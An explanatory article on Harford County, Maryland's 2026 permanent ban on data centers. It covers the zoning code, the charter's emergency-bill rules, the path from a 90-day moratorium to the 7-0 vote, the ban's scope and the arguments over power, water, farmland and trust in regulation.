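# Harford County, Maryland's ban on data centers

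## Harford County, data centers and the power to zone

Harford County is a county of USAFacts estimates about 266,400 people in northeastern Maryland, between the suburbs of Baltimore and the Pennsylvania line.

In June 2026, Harford County became the first county in Maryland to ban data centers outright. The County Council passed Bill 26-011 by 7-0 on June 9, and County Executive Bob Cassilly signed it the next day. The ban replaced a temporary pause that a councilman had proposed in April. Supporters and opponents argued mostly about electricity, water, noise, taxes and jobs. They also argued about the law, because the county's zoning code did not allow data centers even before the ban, and much of the dispute was over how firmly it excluded them.

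### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that store, process or transmit data for users elsewhere. These buildings store the photographs people keep in "the cloud" and run the AI systems behind services like ChatGPT. The Baltimore Banner reported in fall 2025 that Maryland had 41 data centers, about half of them in Frederick County, west of Baltimore.

The computers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat. A data center therefore needs a large, steady supply of power and cooling by air or chilled water, part of which evaporates in many designs. Water use varies with the building's size and design and with the season. Cumberland County (2025), in a Pennsylvania planning paper, gave a range from about 20,000 gallons a day for a smaller center to more than 500,000 for a very large one. Operators also install diesel generators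 for blackouts, sometimes a dozen or more per building.

Engineers measure the power draw in megawatts. A one-megawatt load uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in an hour. A "hyperscale" data center is a very large one built for cloud computing or AI, usually drawing 100 megawatts or more. According to the Banner, such a building can hold 5,000 or more servers in about 100,000 square feet. The Banner also cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate that 100 megawatts is enough for 40,000 to 90,000 homes.

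Harford has 101,795 households, according to survey estimates in the Maryland Department of Planning's *Selected Social Characteristics*. One 100-megawatt building would thus use as much electricity as between two-fifths and nine-tenths of the county's homes. CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers* reported that Steven Overbay, of the county's economic development office, put the figure at more than 100,000 homes when he spoke for the ban. That is above the commission's range for 100 megawatts, though a somewhat larger site would reach it.

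Many developers now plan several buildings on one site, which the industry calls a campus. A proposal for the old Landover Mall in Prince George's County would put five buildings with 4.1 million square feet of floor space on 87 acres. In Frederick County, builders are at work on a 2,100-acre former aluminum smelting site. AI increases power demand further because the chips that train and run large models draw much more power than ordinary servers, and operators link thousands of them together.

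Harford already has a much smaller kind of data center, a Verizon telecommunications facility on Carsins Run Road near Aberdeen. *Bill No. 26-011 Has Passed. Now Defend It* (2026), by Jimmy Paquette, a resident who wants a more exact ban, is the most detailed account of it. Paquette reports that the facility has about 114,000 square feet of buildings and other improvements on 34.5 acres and draws at least 1.8 megawatts but less than 5. His figures need some care because the page lists a 3,000-ton chilled-water plant in one place and only air units in another, and a plant of that size could remove the heat from roughly 10 megawatts.

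The Carsins Run facility is about as large as the typical hyperscale building the Banner describes but, by Paquette's numbers, uses only a fiftieth to a twentieth of the power. A zoning rule that sorted data centers by floor area would put the two in the same class.

### The county and its government

Suburbs fill much of southern Harford County, around Bel Air and along the interstate highway from Baltimore, while farmland covers much of the north. The county's *Data & Demographics* page forecasts 33,326 more residents between 2020 and 2045.

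Maryland lets a county adopt a charter, a kind of local constitution, and take over lawmaking powers that the state legislature would otherwise exercise. Harford County's 1972 charter gives those powers to a seven-member council. Six members each represent a district, and voters countywide elect the seventh, the council president. They also elect the county executive, who runs the departments and may serve no more than two four-year terms in a row. All eight offices are elected at the same time as state offices, and the ban came five months before one of these elections.

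The council can make law only by passing a bill, and only a council member can introduce one. The executive can recommend a law but must find a member to introduce it. The council then advertises and holds a public hearing, and an ordinary bill needs four votes to pass. The council must have an amended bill reprinted before enacting it, and a bill fails if the council does not enact it within 45 days of its introduction. The executive has 21 days after receiving a bill to sign or veto it, and five council members can override a veto.

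Zoning rules go through the same process. The planning department drafts them, but they have no force until the council enacts them. Decisions about a particular property, such as a request to rezone one farm, go through a separate process with sworn testimony and written findings, and the losing side can appeal to the county's Circuit Court. The ban is a general law for the whole county, so it falls under the first process.

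### Four ways a zoning code can treat a use

Harford County's *Zoning Code* (2024) regulates land use with a chart. The rows list uses, from bakeries to truck stops, and the columns list the county's 16 zoning districts. A letter in a cell shows how the code treats that use in that district.

The letter P means the code allows the use by right. An owner who meets the general requirements, such as setbacks and height limits, does not have to persuade anyone that the use is a good idea. Other letters attach conditions. A "special development" has to meet an extra set of design standards, and a "special exception" needs approval from the county's Board of Appeals. Other counties call a special exception a conditional use. Montgomery County's *Zoning Text Amendment No. 26-01* (2026) proposed allowing data centers as conditional uses in certain zones, with minimum standards for where they could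 go.

An empty cell in the chart means that the code does not permit the use in that district. If a use has no row at all, the code presumes that it is prohibited, but the director of planning must determine whether it is "materially similar" to a listed use. If the director finds that it is, the rules for the listed use apply and the director issues a zoning certificate. If not, the use stays prohibited. The council does not vote on the decision.

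An express ban removes that judgment because the code names the use and prohibits it in every district, leaving the director nothing to compare. People call the ban permanent because it has no end date, but a later council could repeal it with four votes and the executive's signature.

A moratorium temporarily stops officials from processing applications but leaves the underlying rules unchanged. Councilman Jacob Bennett introduced one, Bill 26-005, in April 2026. It would have halted site plan approvals, building permits and certificates of occupancy for data centers, according to a summary by Howard County (2026), another Maryland county, southwest of Baltimore. A moratorium can also prevent data centers from being approved as some other permitted use while it lasts. Howard County's own moratorium bill specified that officials could not consider data centers "under any other approved use"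 during the pause.

### Emergency legislation

An ordinary Harford law takes effect 60 days after it becomes law, while an emergency law takes effect the same day. Under the charter, an emergency bill needs five votes instead of four and must declare that an emergency exists, describing it "in clear and specific terms." The emergency must affect public health, safety or welfare. The charter does not define "emergency" any further, which leaves the council considerable discretion. Overriding a veto also takes five votes, so a council that can pass an emergency bill can usually pass it over the executive's objection.

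Residents can petition most county laws, including emergency laws, to a referendum. The charter expressly includes zoning regulations but excludes taxes, appropriations for current expenses, council district lines and decisions about particular properties. A petition needs signatures from five percent of the county's qualified voters within 60 days of the bill becoming law. For a ban signed on June 10, 2026, that period ended on August 9.

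A successful petition suspends an ordinary law until 30 days after voters approve it at the next congressional election, which here would have meant December 2026 at the earliest. An emergency law stays in force in the meantime and lapses only if voters reject it, 30 days after the vote. The council made Bill 26-011 an emergency bill by amendment on May 19, as Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) reported. This closed the 60-day gap and prevented opponents from using a petition to delay the ban through the fall.

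### The law before the ban

Harford County's *Permitted Use Chart by Use Classification* did not list data centers, so they were presumed to be prohibited under the zoning code. Cassilly said in April 2026 that data centers were not permitted anywhere in the county. A spokesperson added that the county had received no formal proposals for one, according to WCBM's *Harford County Council member plans to introduce data center moratorium*. However, outside parties had proposed changes to the zoning code, and the owner of the Mountain Branch Golf Course in Joppa hoped to see a data center on the property.

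The code was less clear than the executive's statement suggests. The version eCode360 publishes online defines a "data processing center" as a facility with one or more computers "used for processing or transmitting data," which would cover a hyperscale campus and many ordinary offices. The chart has no row for that term, but it has one for "business services," which it allows by right in several districts. Harford County's *Zoning Code* (2022) defines business services to include data processing and telecommunications. The chart also lists communication and broadcasting stations.

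A developer could have used these pieces to argue for material similarity. The history of the Carsins Run Road facility would have helped, since the county granted it special exceptions in 1983, 1986 and 1987. According to Paquette, a county hearing examiner approved an expansion in 2022 and described the facility as a "communications station/data center."

The argument looks weak for a hyperscale campus. The other business services in the definition include photocopying, catering and window cleaning, and a planning director could easily conclude that a building with the electricity demand of a small city is not in the same class. The argument would have been stronger for a small telecommunications center. The county executive appoints department heads, including the planning director, and can remove them, so approval by this route was unlikely while Cassilly held the office. A later executive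 could have appointed a director who read the code differently.

Cassilly's administration wanted the ban to ensure that no one could approve a data center "administratively or through future interpretation of the zoning code," according to a press release quoted by Baltimore Fishbowl. WMAR's *County Executive proposes legislation to permanently ban data centers in Harford County* likewise said that the existing code did not "specifically" permit data centers and described the bill as a guard against future loopholes. Cassilly also feared that the council would use a pause to write standards for data centers and then add them to the chart. A future council could still do that, but it would first have to repeal or amend the ban by passing a bill after a public hearing.

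## How a 90-day pause became a permanent ban

The dispute began in April 2026, when Bryan Cornell heard a rumor that someone was considering Mountain Branch, the golf course in Joppa, as the site of a data center campus. Cornell lives behind the course in a house he built on his grandparents' farm, near his parents and daughter. He panicked and thought about selling the house, according to *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban* (Nachman, 2026). Instead, he and Krissy Flatau, who lives across the street from the course, founded a residents' group called Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford.

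At the council meeting on April 21, Councilmember Nolanda Robert confirmed the rumor that a developer was looking at Mountain Branch. WMAR's *Harford County Council introduces bill to pause data center development* quoted her as saying that the developer had come to her office and that she had told them county residents did not want the project. Cassilly said in May that interested parties had approached his administration over the previous year, so county officials had known of the industry's interest for some time before the neighbors did. On April 23, *Harford County weighs 90-day data center moratorium* (Oladimeji, 2026) noted that there was still no formal planning application. Residents' Facebook posts named the data center company CloudHQ as the developer, but nobody had confirmed this.

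Cornell said the group's Facebook page had 50 members at the end of Sunday, April 19, and almost 1,000 two days later. By April 23 it had about 1,300. Members wore green to council meetings to represent the open land they wanted to keep.

An online petition, *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD*, went up on April 21, passed 900 signatures within two days and later reached 5,793. That is about two percent of the county's population, although people outside Harford can sign, and the petition has no legal force. The text rejects data centers anywhere in the county but also asks officials to "explore locations for these developments that do not intrude upon residential life," so the organizers had not fully settled on an outright ban when they wrote it.

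It seems the county executive hadn't either. In a reply on the petition page, Cassilly wrote that he would not support any council bill to allow data centers. But he added that the county needed "a far better understanding" of possible safeguards before it could properly consider any data center legislation, which is close to the usual argument for a moratorium. Robert explicitly called for a moratorium in her reply, during which residents, community leaders and department heads would review the subject.

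### The moratorium bill and the executive's answer

Bennett announced his plan for a moratorium at a council meeting, just after a presentation by the data center industry. WMAR reports that the Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, gave an industry presentation on April 14, while WCBM names the presenter as the Data Center Alliance. Both are probably describing the same event. Council President Patrick Vincenti had invited the speakers, and Cassilly later cited that invitation as one of his reasons for acting.

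When Bennett introduced Bill 26-005 on April 21, he told the meeting that the bill was a warning to developers not to "come knocking on our door." He also said, in a statement that Oladimeji quoted, that the county would use the pause to study data centers and draft rules for them before any developer tried to build one. Someone who wanted no data centers at all could support the warning but be alarmed by the plan to draft rules.

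In early May, Cassilly sent the council a bill for a permanent ban and said that Bennett's talk of drafting regulations had made stronger action necessary. In a press release quoted by Baltimore Fishbowl, he said many residents had seen the moratorium debate as "the opening of Pandora's Box."

Cassilly had some local evidence that a pause leads to regulation, because he had used one that way himself. In April 2023 he signed a moratorium on new warehouses, which the council had passed 6-1. *County Executive Cassilly Signs Warehouse Moratorium into Law Following County Council Passage* (Harford County, 2023) described a three-month pause, with a possible three-month extension, while officials drafted changes to the code. Six months later he signed the resulting law, which limited warehouses to 250,000 square feet (Harford County, 2023). Warehouses under that limit remained legal. A data center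 moratorium could easily have ended the same way, which Bennett's supporters wanted and Cassilly did not.

Accounts differ on the date of Cassilly's proposal. WMAR's *Mapping the data center rush* dates the proposal to Wednesday, May 6, while Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) says he submitted it on Friday, May 8. He may have announced it on the first date and filed it on the second. The difference did not affect the later process, because the time limits for a bill run from its introduction, which was on May 12.

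The moratorium introduced on April 21 was for 90 days. Some residents immediately asked for longer, Bennett said he was open to it, and by May 12 he had proposed 180 days. Reports from April therefore give the shorter figure, and reports of the May 19 hearing give the longer one. The 180-day figure may have come first, because an undated WMAR report mentions a post by Bennett about a 180-day draft. Howard County Council's *Council Bill 31-2026 Fiscal Analysis* (2026) describes the Harford bill as having no exact end date. This may only mean that the days would be counted from enactment, so the end date would not be known until the bill passed.

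### May 12: two bills at once

On May 12 the council was considering both bills, with hearings set for May 19 on the moratorium and June 9 on the ban. Bennett wanted to pass both so that the moratorium would protect the county until the ban took effect. He told the meeting that Cassilly was "sealing the jar" while the council made sure it was airtight.

He wanted 180 days because a 90-day moratorium could have expired before the ban took effect. If the council had passed the moratorium on May 19 and Cassilly had signed it at once, it would have run out on August 17. The ban, as an ordinary bill passed on June 9 and signed on June 10, would have taken effect 60 days after signing, on August 9, just eight days before the moratorium ended. If Cassilly had used the full 21 days the charter gives him to sign, the ban would not have taken effect until the end of August, and the county would have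 had neither law in force for almost two weeks. A 180-day moratorium would have lasted until mid-November.

Others at the meeting wanted one bill instead of two. Lauren Arikan, a state delegate, told the council, "You need one bill, you need one ban," and urged it to use emergency legislation. Brian Tawney of Our Land, Our Home, Our Harford made the same request and pointed out that the state legislature often passes emergency bills. Bennett replied that the council had discussed the option and that he had asked its attorney early on whether there was a legal justification for it, WMAR reported.

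Bill 26-005, which set the 90-day pause, was an emergency act, according to the Howard County analysis. Arikan and Tawney were asking the council to treat the ban the same way.

### The May 19 hearing

The May 19 hearing was formally about the moratorium. Every seat in the Bel Air council chambers was taken, and several people waited in the lobby. Many attendees wore green and carried signs. WMAR counted about 46 speakers.

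Before any residents testified, Bennett announced that he no longer thought his moratorium bill would be needed. He wanted to explore amending Cassilly's bill, which would ban data centers permanently, into emergency legislation. If the council could do that, it could drop the moratorium. The residents had come to testify on a temporary pause that the council was now likely to abandon, but most of their testimony dealt with the permanent ban.

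Many speakers thanked the council and repeated the concerns about power, water and noise that Cassilly and council members had already raised. Some also asked the council to ban battery storage facilities and to find some protection against the state overriding the data center ban. A county cannot really give itself that protection, because its zoning power comes from the state.

Bill Vasilakopoulos, the owner of Mountain Branch, spoke against both bills. WMAR reported that it was the first time he had publicly presented his side to the council. He called himself "the target of this legislation" and objected that the usual two or three minutes per speaker were not enough to explain his case. He asked the council to write strict standards for power, water and noise instead of passing a moratorium or a ban. The course's general manager then presented a community benefits agreement, a contract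 in which the developer would promise to preserve land, protect taxpayers and provide local jobs.

Labor unions supported the project. Ryan Ambrose of UA Local 486, which represents plumbers and steamfitters, said that if Harford turned data centers away, the jobs and revenue would go elsewhere. Other opponents of the ban argued that the country will need data centers whatever Harford does, or that builders can reduce the environmental damage. Baltimore Fishbowl reported that some of them, unlike Vasilakopoulos, preferred a moratorium during which the council would write guidelines. This was Bennett's original plan, which had just lost its sponsor.

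After the speakers had finished, the council voted unanimously to amend Bill 26-011 into an emergency bill. The owner, his manager and the unions had made a fairly detailed case for regulation, but it did not change any votes. Bill 26-005 was withdrawn after the vote.

### Why the council no longer needed the moratorium

The moratorium's remaining purpose was to cover the wait between the ban's signing and its effective date. An emergency law has no such wait. Once the council expected the ban to take effect the day Cassilly signed it, a pause would have covered only the three weeks from May 19 to June 10.

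During those three weeks, Harford had no express prohibition on data centers, temporary or permanent. A developer was still unlikely to obtain an approval in that time, because the zoning code already presumed that data centers were prohibited, no application was pending, and the planning director worked for an executive who had just proposed to ban them.

The council also had to pass the moratorium or lose it before it could vote on the permanent ban. The charter's 45-day limit on Bill 26-005 ran out on June 5, four days before the hearing on the ban.

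Harford gave up the time set aside for study when Bennett's bill died, and the council decided on a permanent ban three weeks later. Bennett had promised research broadly similar to what Baltimore County required in the moratorium it passed in February, which ordered its planning board to report on electricity and water use, tax revenue and possible regulations.

### The June 9 vote and the signing

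The hearing on the ban again filled the room to capacity, with an overflow crowd outside. WMAR reported 46 speakers, but it had also reported about 46 for May 19, so the match may be a coincidence or one of the counts may be wrong. CBS News and WCBM both put the June turnout at "dozens," which is the safest description.

Someone read Cassilly's testimony to the council for him. In it, he said he saw no reason for a moratorium because the county had already researched the question and concluded that it lacked the electricity for hyperscale centers. Steven Overbay of the county's economic development office made the same case at the hearing. The supporters who followed included Cornell, who told the council that Harford was leading the state and the country, and Anne Blocker, a resident who responded to the promise of jobs by saying that the county was not struggling economically.

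The opposition had changed since May. Vasilakopoulos sent a letter instead of speaking. WCBM's *Harford County becomes first Maryland county to ban data centers* (2026) quoted his two main complaints. He wrote that officials had known of the Mountain Branch proposal "long before the original moratorium was discussed," so he did not see how it could suddenly be an emergency. He also objected that the council was passing a permanent ban without the county's supporting studies in the public record. The second complaint has some force, because Cassilly said repeatedly that his administration had "carefully researched" the effects of data centers, and a resident asked to accept a permanent law based on that research could reasonably expect to read it.

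Another speaker said that everyone in the room used data centers every day, and that a county with a ban would depend on its neighbors "in perpetuity."

Some people who shared the council's aim criticized the bill's wording. State Senator J.B. Jennings warned that the wrong terminology would shut down facilities nobody meant to ban, forcing the council to reopen the law. Jimmy Paquette said he was happy with the restrictions but that the bill did not distinguish a hyperscale campus from the telecommunications facility already operating on Carsins Run Road.

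Council members answered that they were open to amending the language later but wanted to pass the ban that night. The charter gave them a reason to hurry. A new definition would have meant reprinting the bill, which would probably have pushed the vote to another meeting. The 45-day limit on Bill 26-011 ran out on June 26, which left time for one more round of drafting, but not much. Vincenti called the vote a no-brainer. The council passed the bill 7-0, two more votes than an emergency measure needs.

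Cassilly signed the bill on June 10, seven weeks after Bennett introduced the 90-day pause, and it took effect the same day. In response, the Maryland Tech Council called the bill "vague, legally dubious" and said it exposed the county to lawsuits.

### What the ban covers

Paquette describes Bill 26-011 as a single sentence with no definitions, size threshold or performance standards, and places it at Section 267-8(J) of the zoning code, in the article on administration and enforcement. WMAR's paraphrase is that the bill "prohibits data centers from all zoning districts in the county." Paquette's web page about the bill also includes his own proposed amendment, a much longer ordinance with a five-megawatt limit and penalties of up to $5 million, which was not part of what the council passed.

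The ban covers every zoning district, so it rules out a project like the one at Mountain Branch. The golf course is in Joppa, which is unincorporated and therefore subject to county zoning, and nobody disputes that a hyperscale campus is a data center. It is less clear how far the ban reaches in four other cases.

The ban almost certainly does not close the existing Carsins Run Road site. Paquette reports that the site became a "non-conforming use" after the county changed its zoning code in 2008, meaning that its use was lawful when it began but would not be allowed under current rules. An owner can normally continue such a use. The ban could make further expansion harder, however, because the hearing examiner's 2022 decision described the site partly as a data center, and a neighbor who opposed an enlargement could now cite that description.

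Hospitals, colleges and banks have server rooms that do much the same work as a small data center. Zoning officials usually treat such a room as part of the building's main use and will probably continue to, but the bill doesn't require this. If they applied the code's broad definition of a "data processing center," the ban would cover ordinary offices too. Cassilly wanted the ban to remove the planning director's discretion over data centers. It did so for large ones, but the director now has to decide which small ones count as data centers, without a definition to work from.

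The ban should not apply inside Harford's three incorporated municipalities, Aberdeen, Bel Air and Havre de Grace, because each has its own zoning. A developer with a site in Aberdeen would deal with Aberdeen's officials and code. The same gap has caused an argument in Washington County, in western Maryland. Hagerstown Rapid Response (2026), an activist blog, reported in *Washington County Just Admitted Its Data Center Moratorium Is Bullshit* that the county had published a statement on September 30 explaining that its moratorium did not apply in any of its nine municipalities. The post is angry, but the rule it describes is the ordinary division of zoning power between Maryland's counties and towns. Harford's residents spent two months persuading the county council, and they would have to persuade each of the three town governments separately to get a countywide ban.

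Aberdeen Proving Ground, a large Army testing base, occupies much of the county's shoreline on the Chesapeake Bay. A county cannot use zoning to stop the federal government from building on its own land, so the Army could build a data center there for its own use despite the ban. Whether the ban would apply to a private company leasing land on the base is a harder legal question. The issue of federal land also came up in Anne Arundel County, home to the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, when the legislator Nathan Volke proposed a ban there. Gellman (2026) observed in *Can the county home to the NSA and US Cyber Command ban data centers?* that a county ban would not end federal building.

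The ban therefore covers the unincorporated, non-federal part of Harford County, including most of the farmland and open space that the residents in green were worried about.

### Since June

The ban was still in force two months later, on August 10, when Nachman wrote that 13 Maryland counties had temporary moratoriums and only Harford had a ban. The 60-day period for gathering signatures against the law had ended on August 9. Nachman described a court dispute over data centers in Frederick County but mentioned no suit against Harford and no amendment to its ban, though the council had been open to amending it in June.

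Cassilly told Nachman that he expected other counties to follow because the state has so little power to spare. *How 2 political outsiders led the push for Maryland's first data center ban* (Bansil, 2026) reported on September 15 that Harford was still the only Maryland county with a permanent ban. Thirteen counties had temporary moratoriums, which is what Bennett had first proposed for Harford.

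The county executive's office and all seven council seats were up for election in November 2026. The ban stays in the code whoever holds those offices. The choice of executive matters more for borderline cases, such as a telephone switching station or a server room, because the executive's planning director would decide whether they are data centers.

On May 12, four weeks before the ban passed, Tawney spoke of expanding the residents' group into "Our Land, Our Home, Our Maryland." After the June vote, Cornell called the ban "phase 1" and said the next phase was at the state level. Jennings expected the state legislature to take up data centers at its next session, which begins in January 2027. The legislature could restrict data centers across Maryland, as the group hopes, or limit counties' power to exclude them, as some speakers on May 19 had feared.

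## The case for banning data centers outright

Supporters of the ban had to show that Harford should keep data centers out, and that it should do so permanently without first pausing to study them. Most of their testimony concerned the first point. The second was harder to argue because Bennett's moratorium would also have kept data centers out, at least temporarily. Cassilly gave the fullest argument for going straight to a ban.

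### Cassilly's argument

The argument starts with the county's finding that it had too little power for hyperscale data centers. Cassilly cited this finding in his June 9 testimony, and Nachman quotes him as calling it "grossly irresponsible" to allow the centers anyway. He partly blamed the state's green energy policies, which his administration believed had already made it difficult to generate power in Maryland. He said other counties that allowed data centers would have to "inflate all the energy prices" for residents who were already struggling to pay.

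If he was right, a pause for study had little to offer, because the county already had the information that decided the matter.

Outsiders cannot check the finding, since the county's studies were not in the public record when the council voted. It also applies only to data centers that would draw on the grid. The owner of Mountain Branch said the project there would generate its own power, and some critics allowed for that possibility. In WMAR's *Harford councilman advocates moratorium on data centers* (2026), Chuck Huber of Bel Air complained about the drain on the grid "unless they bring their own energy sources." The electricity argument is a good reason to refuse grid-powered hyperscale centers while the power shortage lasts, but the ban has no end date and so needs further justification.

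Cassilly also argued that the pause itself was risky, which was the point of his "Pandora's Box" remark. In the same press release, quoted by Baltimore Fishbowl, he said he was proposing a ban "rather than creating a legislative pathway for these projects." Bennett had said that if data centers did come, the county should make sure "that the benefits outmatch the harms." But a county needs rules of that kind, such as noise limits, only if it is going to allow data centers.

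In a social media post that WCBM quoted, Bennett angrily denied that any council member was considering a bill to allow data centers, and asked whether Cassilly was not paying attention or was trying to misinform the public. Bennett was probably right about his colleagues, all of whom later voted for the ban. But Cassilly's argument holds even if no council member wanted a data center. Once the county has written standards, a developer can offer to meet them, and a council that still refuses has to explain why meeting its own standards is not enough.

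The warehouse moratorium of 2023 supports Cassilly here. Warehouses were legal before that pause, so the size limit that followed made the code stricter. Data centers were already presumed to be prohibited, so new rules for them could only have made the code looser unless the study ended in an express ban. Cassilly also knew from experience that such rules involve bargaining. According to Harford County, he said when he signed the warehouse limit that he had known passing it would require cooperation. Bargaining over data centers would have started from a full prohibition, so any compromise would have allowed some of them.

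The last argument for an express ban is that it prevents officials from approving a data center by reinterpreting the code. Paquette thinks there was no such danger, because the old code left "no legal opening to exploit," and he writes that the ban gave developers a written law to challenge. His own research on the Carsins Run Road facility suggests otherwise. He describes the county managing that site for forty years through "one-off decisions," most recently the 2022 expansion. Because the facility already existed, this is a weak precedent for approving a new hyperscale campus. Still, the county let a facility that its own examiner called a data center expand under a code that, according to Cassilly, permitted none.

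### How the supporters came to want a ban

In April, Cassilly wanted "a far better understanding" of the necessary safeguards before the county considered any data center legislation. By early May, about three weeks later, he was proposing a permanent ban and saying that his administration had "carefully researched" the effects of data centers.

In both months Cassilly opposed any bill that would bring data centers to Harford, and he may have meant his April statement as a reason for the council to do nothing. But that statement is hard to reconcile with his June testimony that a pause was pointless because the research was done. He had no need to ask for a better understanding in April if the county had already finished its research, and if it finished in the next three weeks, the work was quick for a permanent law.

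Cassilly said Bennett's talk of drafting regulations had forced him to act. That may be true, although Bennett was already talking about "proper guardrails" in his reply to the April statement. Opposition had also grown, with the residents' Facebook group going from 50 members to almost 1,000 in two days. It was an election year, and pressure from voters seems to at least partly explain the decision. Responding to voters is proper for an elected official, but that pressure makes the county's unpublished research look less important to the decision than Cassilly suggested.

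The residents changed their position too. In WMAR's *'We need real action'*, broadcast before Bennett introduced his bill, Brian Tawney said the neighbors were "not trying to stop all data center development," in Harford or elsewhere. He called a 90-day pause "a great start" and wanted time to work out the right uses for agricultural land. By May 12 he was asking the council for an emergency ban. By August, Cornell and Flatau were telling Nachman that they did not want data centers anywhere in Maryland.

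Hines-Acosta (2026) reports in the Chesapeake Bay Journal that Cornell and Flatau pushed for a ban because they believed a moratorium would just lead to more data centers. Cassilly made the same argument. That belief would explain why people who first asked for better siting later rejected the process that would have produced siting rules.

### Homes, farmland and decisions that nobody can undo

Cornell's property covers 17 acres and borders the golf course, according to Bansil. Flatau told Nachman she "couldn't stand the thought" of her children and grandchildren never wanting to visit because of an industrial site across the street. Tawney said he and his neighbors had spent their hard-earned money to live near farms, and had not moved there "to be in an industrial park."

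The residents' petition, *Stop Data Centers in Harford County, MD*, makes the same objection on behalf of the whole county. It describes families who have farmed the land for generations and warns that a data center at Mountain Branch could change the area forever. It also names solar farms as a threat, which suggests that the organizers object more to industrial building on open land than to computing. They insist that they are not a "Not In My Backyard" movement.

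This argument is forceful because a mistaken ban would be easier to undo than a mistaken approval. The council can repeal a ban with an ordinary bill, though the county will have lost some years of tax revenue and perhaps a particular developer. If the county allows a campus and regrets it, the neighbors will probably live beside it for decades. Approvals are hard to withdraw even before construction. Jessica Fitzwater, the Frederick County executive, told Nachman that "there isn't a mechanism to take away approvals that were already given."

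Will Jawando, a council member in Montgomery County, near Washington, had proposed a two-year pause and warned that once a data center is built "you can't go back." That is a strong reason for a county to wait, but a moratorium also keeps the land as it is. To prefer a permanent ban for that reason, a resident must also expect the county to decide badly when the pause ends.

Supporters also argued that Harford did not need data centers to prosper. Anne Blocker told the council that the county was not struggling, and said young families would keep buying homes and starting businesses there without data centers, CBS News reported. Cornell dismissed the tax revenue as "just another promise of financial prosperity" and asked Hines-Acosta whether every county in the country really needs data centers. That is a fair reply to people who say the buildings are inevitable, because the country can need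 many more data centers without needing one in Joppa, though the same argument applies to every other county.

### Distrust of promised safeguards

Vasilakopoulos tried to answer the residents' fears on May 19, telling the council, "We're not asking for blind trust; we're asking for real standards," according to WMAR. This did not reassure many opponents, because standards depend on the people who write and enforce them.

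Brittany Baker, Maryland director of the environmental group Chesapeake Climate Action Network, told Hines-Acosta that nondisclosure agreements and backdoor deals between the industry and local leaders had left a "vacuum of information." Baker was speaking about the region and did not accuse Harford of making such agreements, but nearby cases are well documented. In Calvert County, in southern Maryland, emails show that county staff talked with data center developers for years before anyone filed an application. One resident, Melissa Emmal, first learned of the plans from Amazon job listings.

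In Prince William County, Virginia, officials rushed to rezone land beside the Manassas battlefield for a campus of 37 data centers. The Virginia Court of Appeals found on March 31 that the county had not followed the rules on public notice. David Duncan, president of the American Battlefield Trust, one of the groups that sued, doubted that the plaintiffs could have stopped the project if the county had "done it the right way." Opponents of data centers can take little comfort from the ruling, since it depended on the county breaking its own procedures.

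Harford residents had reasons of their own to be suspicious. Developers had been approaching the administration for a year, and the public learned about Mountain Branch through a rumor. At the 2022 hearing on Carsins Run Road, a neighbor complained about stormwater, generator noise and light. According to Paquette, the examiner largely dismissed these complaints as unsubstantiated because the county had no written standards to measure them against.

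Paquette concludes that the county should write strict standards, while most of the ban's supporters concluded the opposite. Both responses are reasonable. Written limits would have given that neighbor a rule to cite. But a later council can loosen a limit with four votes, the same number it takes to repeal the ban. The ban's advantage is that its repeal would be easy to notice. A council that wanted to let data centers in would have to vote on that question in public, whereas a change to a decibel limit or a setback might attract hardly anyone to the hearing.

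### A ban first and rules later

Some campaigners support a ban without expecting it to last forever. *It's Time To Ban New Data Centers in Maryland* (2026), published by the Ellis/Andrews campaign for the Green Party's nomination for governor and lieutenant governor, calls for a statewide ban on permits and construction. It says that a ban has to come first but "does not need to be the end point," and that Maryland could later allow data centers under strict rules if it found a way to regulate them in the public interest.

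The campaign favors a ban because it believes the state should not trust the industry, or the politicians who promise to regulate it, until they have earned that trust. A moratorium, in its view, assumes that Maryland wants the industry and only needs time to work out the details. The candidates cite sports betting as a case where state leaders let an industry shape its own regulations in return for revenue. They also worry that a pause gives developers time to regroup.

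This position is more flexible than Cassilly's, and in one way it fits Harford's law better than the word "permanent" does, because any later council can repeal the ban. But it weakens one of his arguments. If the county should eventually consider rules, someone has to study the subject and draft them, which Bennett wanted to do during the pause. Under a ban, though, data centers would stay illegal if the drafting failed or ran late.

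Angie McCarthy, who chairs Marylanders for Data Center Reform, a coalition of 62 environmental and community organizations, would try regulation first. She told Nachman that a permanent ban may be worth considering if a county and its residents cannot agree on regulations. Harford never tested whether they could agree, because the council dropped the moratorium before anyone had drafted regulations.

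### Support across party lines

Cassilly, a Republican, and Bennett, a Democrat, both came to support the same bill. Krystal Oriadha, the Democratic chair of the Prince George's County Council, told Inside Climate News, "I support a full ban," and described her county's two-year pause as a compromise (*Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*). Taylor Frazier McCollum, who campaigns against the Landover project and works with the Green candidates, said the issue "crosses party lines."

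The ban's supporters agree more about data centers than about the cause of Maryland's problem. Cassilly blames green energy policies for the shortage of power. The Ellis/Andrews campaign blames governors of both parties for courting the industry, Republican Larry Hogan with tax breaks in 2020 and Democrat Wes Moore with easier permitting in 2024. A coalition like this can pass a ban more easily than it could write regulations, because its members would disagree about what power plants to build and whom to trust with enforcement.

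More people are wary of data centers than support banning them. In WCBM's *Baltimore County Councilman proposes data center bill amid state regulation efforts*, Brian Chisholm, a Republican state delegate from Anne Arundel County, objected to any data center that came without "a feasible plan" for its energy. A good enough plan could satisfy Chisholm, but it would not satisfy Cornell.

### Facts and the kind of place residents want

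Several of the supporters' arguments are factual claims that could turn out to be wrong, including that Harford lacks enough electricity for a hyperscale center and that pauses in other counties tend to end in approvals. Supporters also predict that officials will fail to enforce safeguards, a concern that a county could partly address by publishing its dealings with developers and paying for independent inspections.

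Technical fixes would not satisfy the wish to keep Harford rural. Even if a developer supplied its own power, used almost no water and ran silent machines, Tawney would still have an industrial park where he had expected farms. The petition rejects data centers anywhere they might affect residents' quality of life even "fractionally," a standard no engineering could meet. Cassilly appealed to the same wish when he said that growth should match the "values and expectations of our residents."

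A county is entitled to act on such preferences, and zoning has always reflected them to some extent. But it is hard to know how widely people share them. The people who attend hearings care most, and people outside the county could sign the petition. The 7-0 vote is better evidence, because all seven seats were up for election five months later and no member thought it worth voting no.

The preference for open land is a strong reason to keep a data center campus off a golf course surrounded by farms and houses, but a much weaker reason to keep one off land the county has already zoned for industry. To justify a ban in every district, supporters must also argue from the shortage of electricity or their distrust of officials.

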